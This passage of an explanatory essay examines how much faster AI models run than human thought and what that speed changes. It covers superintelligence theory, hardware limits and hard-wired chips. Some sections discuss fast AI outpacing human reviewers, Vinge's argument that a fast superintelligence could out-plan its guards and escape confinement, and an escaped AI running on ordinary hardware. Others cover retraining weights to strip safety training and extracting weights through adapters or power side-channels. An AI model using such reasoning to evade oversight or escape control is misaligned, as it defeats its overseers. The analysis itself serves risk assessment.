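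Human review may explain part of the gap between the number of agents and the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company cautions that this overstates the productivity gain, and code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Amdahl's law applies here too, since writing code faster doesn't shorten the time people spend reviewing it.

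Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same eightfold figure. Under several standard economic models, he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. His calculation assumes a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Even if he is right, Anthropic's progress may not have doubled, because its researchers still share a limited number of chips for experiments.

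## Whether a much faster AI would be different in kind

A faster chip gives a model's users the same answers sooner. Some writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think enough speed would make an AI a new kind of mind. Others expect it only to produce ordinary thoughts more quickly.

### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. *Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that a quality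 superintelligence must be at least as fast as a human mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms' advantages to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at from the start, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. For instance, a fast mind could spend what felt like centuries on AI research and design a cleverer mind, and a clever mind could design faster chips.

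How strange a fast mind would be depends on its speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's description of someone who thinks 10,000 times as fast as normal and sees a dropped teacup take several hours to fall. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which at that speed would feel like about 75 minutes rather than several hours. Bostrom writes that at a million times normal speed, a mind could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Cerebras's claimed speed for Kimi K2.6 is about 120 times Steinhardt's figure for human thought. At that rate, the teacup would seem to fall for less than a minute.

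The number of copies of an AI that developers can run is growing much faster than the speed of each copy. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips, more chips and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that lasted a decade, they calculate, developers could run more than eight billion copies for every one they can run today. Nothing in the hardware record suggests that a single copy would speed up nearly as much.

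### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called human-level thinking at high speed "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock rate. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better.

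A sped-up dog is a problem for Bostrom's claim about indirect reach, because a dog can't do AI research and so would never build a cleverer mind, however long it had. A sped-up human-level mind might build one, since people can do AI research. Speed can therefore lead to a higher quality of intelligence only above some level of ability, and nobody knows exactly where that level is.

A fast mind also has to keep learning. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI researchers could spend the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics that people discovered five years ago. To do that in five years, one mind would have to run at 200,000 times human speed. At 120 times, it would get 600 years. Many copies could make up the difference only if they could combine what they learned. A current model's weights don't change while it writes, so its developer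 would have to train it on the copies' results.

### What speed costs in Hanson's economy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy run by "ems", which are computer simulations of particular human brains. He expects the hourly cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Neurons are slow and work in parallel, so one fast circuit could simulate many of them in turn. To double an em's speed, its owner would buy twice as many circuits and have each one simulate half as many neurons.

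In that range, a year of an em's thinking would cost the same whether it took a year or, at a thousand times human speed, about nine hours. Hanson expects a thousand times human speed to be typical, with managers and programmers running fast because they have more to coordinate.

Communication delay is one reason not to run ems faster. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so an em at a thousand times human speed would react in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time. Allowing for a round trip, two such ems could talk without noticeable delay only within 15 kilometres of each other, which is the figure Hanson gives. Hanson also thinks that minds become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, which such an em would reach in only a few months of calendar time.

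Very slow ems save less than one might expect. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em needs about the same memory at any speed, so

hourly cost = memory + computing × speed

Suppose that at human speed, memory costs 1 per cent as much as computing. At a hundredth of human speed, the two cost the same, and halving the speed from there cuts the total cost by only a quarter.

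Language models on GPUs don't follow Hanson's rule. On the GB200 rack, a token cost many times as much at high speeds as at low ones. If AI hardware stays like this, most copies will run at moderate speeds, and owners will keep the fast ones for work where time is valuable. Even in his own scenario, Hanson doesn't think faster minds alone would raise economic growth much. He expects most of the increase to come from other causes, especially factories that could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

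### Why clock rates don't measure thinking speed

Bostrom notes that electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that such ratios are a poor guide to an AI's thinking speed, because every useful step of a model's work takes more than one clock cycle.

An A100 ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Reading from its nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 or more. With other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers and two multiplications in sequence per layer, which gives

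200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

or 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 28 million ticks.

Hardware has since far exceeded 50 tokens a second. In 2024, the best GPU services already ran Llama 3 70B at about 150. The 100 microseconds was the time for an efficient multiplication, and an operator willing to pay for idle arithmetic units can go faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on Gwern's website, cites a Cerebras demonstration of a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second. Taalas says its HC1 generates a whole token in 59 microseconds, less than Erdil allowed for one multiplication.

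Erdil's comparison with the brain has held up better. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as an H100, while using 20 watts instead of the H100's 700. The next table gives estimates of the arithmetic needed for a single answer on three fast systems, counting two operations per weight for each token.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed (Steinhardt's measure) | Operations per second for one answer |
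|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights, on Cerebras | 1,500 | 180 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights, on Groq | 3,431 | 410 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, on the HC1 | about 17,000 (company figure) | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |

All three do about a quarter as much arithmetic per second as Erdil's estimate for the brain. However, someone who replied to him pointed out that such an estimate counts what happens inside the brain, and that another method might produce the same thoughts with far less computing. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies with fewer operations than a brain does.

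The table also illustrates a tradeoff that Erdil raised in the discussion. Better models tend to take longer per token, so the fastest model is often the least capable. The HC1 is 11 times as fast as the Cerebras system but runs a model about a ninth of the size. Erdil gave the example of GPT-4, which took longer per token than GPT-3.5 but which he considered faster at thinking through any difficult task. He said that a calculator would think faster than GPT-4 if judged by raw speed.

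Another participant suggested comparing times only on tasks that both systems can do, since a system that can't solve a problem is neither faster nor slower at it. This seems the most useful definition. The participant judged that the language models of the time were already 10 to 100 times as fast as people by that standard.

A commenter who works on AI chips thought that speeds a million times the brain's were physically possible if every weight had its own multiplier. The commenter estimated that 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. Erdil replied that signals need time to cross so much silicon. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, the chip would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300,000 ticks a second. The hard-wired weights in the HC1, a later chip, are far smaller than the commenter assumed. At its density,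 175 billion weights would fit on about 22 chips. But the HC1 takes 1.8 microseconds per layer, while the commenter had allowed roughly ten ticks of a several-gigahertz clock, which is a few nanoseconds.

### When the world doesn't wait

Extra speed lets a model do something new when events continue while it thinks. The table shows how long different amounts of reasoning take.

| Length of reasoning | At 50 tokens per second | At 750 | At 17,000 |
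|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 13 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 1 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 22 minutes | 1 minute |
| 100 million tokens | 23 days | 1.5 days | 1.6 hours |

Suppose an intruder in a company's network will reach the backups in an hour, and working out how to stop the attack takes a million tokens of reasoning that can't be split. At 750 tokens a second, a model finishes in time for the company to save its data. At 50, the same model reaches the same conclusion more than four hours too late. The last column is hypothetical for the longer cases because the HC1 has far too little memory for such long texts.

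Controlling a moving object gives an even sharper threshold. When a one-metre stick with its weight at the top is balanced on end, a small lean grows about 2.7-fold every 0.32 seconds. A model that has to write 100 tokens before each correction responds after 0.1 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second. By then a lean of one degree has grown to 1.4 degrees, and the model can still push the stick upright. At 50 tokens a second it responds after two seconds, when the stick has already fallen, and a cleverer model with the same delay would also be too late.

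*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes speed, accuracy and intelligence as partial substitutes for one another in control tasks. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape its opponent is forming, with no understanding of strategy. AlphaStar, an AI that played the war game StarCraft, could beat people partly because it handled individual units quickly and precisely. Researchers limited its speed to make the contest more informative, but nobody would impose such a limit in a real conflict.

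In financial markets, a trader may only need to be slightly faster than everyone else. The essay mentions high-frequency trading, where a lead of a nanosecond can decide who gets most of the trades. Language models are far too slow for that, since even the HC1 takes 59,000 nanoseconds per token, but traders could use them to interpret news faster than their rivals. If analyzing a central bank's statement takes 100 tokens, one trader might act after 0.13 seconds and another after two seconds, by which time the price may have moved. If both buy the same chip, both have paid for it and neither has an advantage. Sandberg (2018), writing about speed in general, warns that greater speed can widen inequalities and make competitors less careful about safety.

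Preparation can often replace speed, though. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. The company that owns the shop makes decisions slowly, but it has already hired and instructed an employee who can react at once. In the same way, a slow model could write a small, fast program to balance the stick. A well-prepared slow mind can do what a faster one can, except when a surprise calls for new thinking before a deadline. Such cases exist in security, conflict and emergencies, but they are a small part of intellectual work.

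### What stays slow

*Serial speedup of LLMs is going to matter way more than parallel*, a forum post, claims that running an AI faster matters more than running more copies of it in fields such as mathematics and software, where each test of an idea takes less than a second and costs less than a cent. The post excludes archaeology, spaceflight and much of laboratory science, where tests are slow or expensive. Its author first estimated that AI could be 30,000 times faster than people, then cut this to about 100 times after a reader found a mistake. The evidence is mostly loose analogy, such as that a hundred years of research produce more than ten years do.

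In those fields, a fast mind would mostly wait. A cell culture that needs three days would seem to take about eight years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. The mind could plan its next experiments in the meantime, but it couldn't learn the result any sooner. Sandberg adds that fast decisions aren't necessarily better, because they may be based on little data. Robots are also limited because motors can accelerate only so fast and cameras need time to collect light.

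A faster AI would also have to wait for people. If a customer takes ten seconds to reply, a model at 120 times human speed waits the equivalent of 20 minutes. At a million times, it would wait nearly four months. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's post expects that an AI will someday do all the work of founding a company, and will do the parts that don't involve waiting for others 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Hiring, negotiation and court cases would continue at close to their present pace.

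A faster chip also doesn't stop a model from making mistakes. METR's 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview means that the model completes tasks of that length about half the time. On a chip 1,000 times as fast as a person, it would spend about a minute on such a task and still fail about half the time. If the risk of error stayed constant and no errors were corrected, the chance of completing 40 hours of work would be about 18 per cent, and for a 2,000-hour working year it would be almost zero. In 2024 the chip engineer in the discussion thought greater speed was useless because models went wrong within minutes. That objection has weakened as models have become more reliable. Where a model can test its work, a fast chip also lets it find and fix mistakes sooner.

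Chess shows how speed can improve the quality of play, and how it can fail to. According to Erdil, chess programs on ordinary computers around 1997 were well below the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on a supercomputer, was about as strong as he was. Erdil argues that the ordinary programs could have played as well with far more time per move, so Deep Blue's advantage at normal time limits came from faster hardware. But another participant replied that when both sides got more time, people gained more than programs. People searched fewer moves but chose them better, so they could follow the important lines further, while the programs spent most of the extra time on bad moves. A fast but weak model may likewise spend most of its extra time on bad options when a problem is open-ended. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) lists speed as one of several qualities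 of AI agents, but predicts that intelligence and access to tools will matter most for inequality between their users.

A clean experiment on these questions would hold the model and the number of tokens fixed and change only the speed. Scores on an ordinary exam without a time limit should be the same at either speed, because the chip doesn't change which tokens the model is likely to write. So the experiment would need a setting that keeps changing, such as a simulated network attack or a market. Cerebras's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol at two speeds comes fairly close, but the speed-ups it reported are evidence about waiting time and don't settle whether the faster version could succeed at something the slower one couldn't.

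### How long a reviewer has

A person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 5.5 tokens a second. At that pace, they would need about 9 hours to read what a model writes in an hour at 50 tokens a second, and about 137 hours if the model writes at 750.

If the model has to wait for approval, review takes up more of the total time as the model gets faster, and soon takes up most of it. For a task with an hour of writing and ten minutes of review, writing 14 times as fast cuts the total from 70 minutes to about 14, a speedup of only about five times. If the model doesn't wait, a reviewer who once had an hour to notice a mistake and stop the work now has about four minutes. Sandberg names this inability to track fast changes as one way people could lose control of them.

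Vinge used an extreme case to argue against confining a superintelligence. If it thinks a million times as fast as the people guarding it, it can do a year's worth of planning in 32 seconds. At 120 times human speed, it would get 40 days' worth of thinking done during an eight-hour night. An operator can avoid this by pausing the model whenever nobody is watching, but then loses much of the benefit of the fast chip.

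### What hard-wiring changes besides speed

Bostrom's list of digital minds' advantages over brains includes two that don't depend on speed. People can edit software easily without damaging it, and copy it as often as they like. A model built into a chip loses most of the first advantage and much of the second. In these respects it is more like a brain than a program, and this is a clearer difference in kind than any that follows from its speed.

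Li, whose proposed chip would plug into a laptop, accepts that hard-wiring doesn't suit systems that have to keep learning, adapt to each user or change every month. Li recommends it for products with a life of one to two years, such as tools for medical diagnosis and legal document analysis. Mistakes in these fields can do serious harm. If a hard-wired diagnostic model turned out to recommend a dangerous dose, its maker would have to block the advice with separate software or replace every chip.

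Taalas's chip can load an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which allows some repairs. But with the thin tables in the earlier example, the adapter can change a layer's output in only 16 of 4,096 independent directions. The faulty weights also stay in place, so the old behaviour returns if someone removes the adapter. Li suggests keeping 30 to 40 per cent of the weights in rewritable memory and estimates that this would preserve 70 to 80 per cent of the energy saving, but leaves the design for future work.

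The same features affect tampering. Anyone who has the weights of an ordinary model can retrain it to ignore its safety training. Hard-wired weights can't be retrained, but an attacker who could load an adapter might achieve much the same result. A chip that doesn't accept adapters would resist this attack, but its owner couldn't use one to correct the model.

Copying a model that is hard-wired into chips takes thousands of times longer than copying one stored as a file. A 500-gigabyte model takes about seven minutes to send over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second, and any suitable set of GPUs can then run it. More hard-wired copies require more chips, which Taalas says take two months for a new model. The chip engineer in the discussion of Erdil's post argued that if the fastest models need special hardware, an AI that escaped its owners' control would be too slow to compete on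 ordinary computers, and governments could keep track of who has the special chips. Others objected that a capable system might find ways to run well on older hardware. The limit on copying also depends on keeping the weights secret, because the developer still has them as a file, and anyone who gets that file can run the model on GPUs, though more slowly.

For the same reason, hard-wiring protects against only some thefts. An intruder on the network can't download weights that exist only as wiring. According to Li, someone with the chip would have to strip it layer by layer and photograph the circuits, which takes three to six months if the chip was made with an older manufacturing process. Li estimates that this would cost over $50,000, compared with about $2,000 for copying weights from an ordinary system. Li's $50,000 figure looks too low, because Li also says the equipment rents for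 $5,000 to $10,000 a day, and 90 days at the lower rate would cost $450,000.

Measuring the chip's power consumption may be a cheaper way to extract the weights. Because the weights never change, power consumption follows the same pattern whenever the chip processes the same input. Someone who recorded it over millions of cycles might be able to work out the weights statistically. Li expects defences against this to add 10 to 20 per cent to the chip's area and power. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for billions of weights, and earlier attacks of this type recovered keys of 128 to 256 bits. But attackers would have unlimited time to try on a chip sold to the public, unlike one in a guarded data centre.

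Li's design is meant for such public use. The whole system, including the laptop's processor, would draw 7 to 12 watts, and Li also suggests using the design in cars, robots and household devices. A model in a device with no internet connection keeps working if its developer withdraws it or goes out of business, which is useful to the owner, but the developer also can't correct the model, see how people use it or switch it off. Developers already lack this control over open models that people have downloaded, but the owner of an ordinary computer can install a better version, while the owner of a hard-wired device has to buy a new chip.
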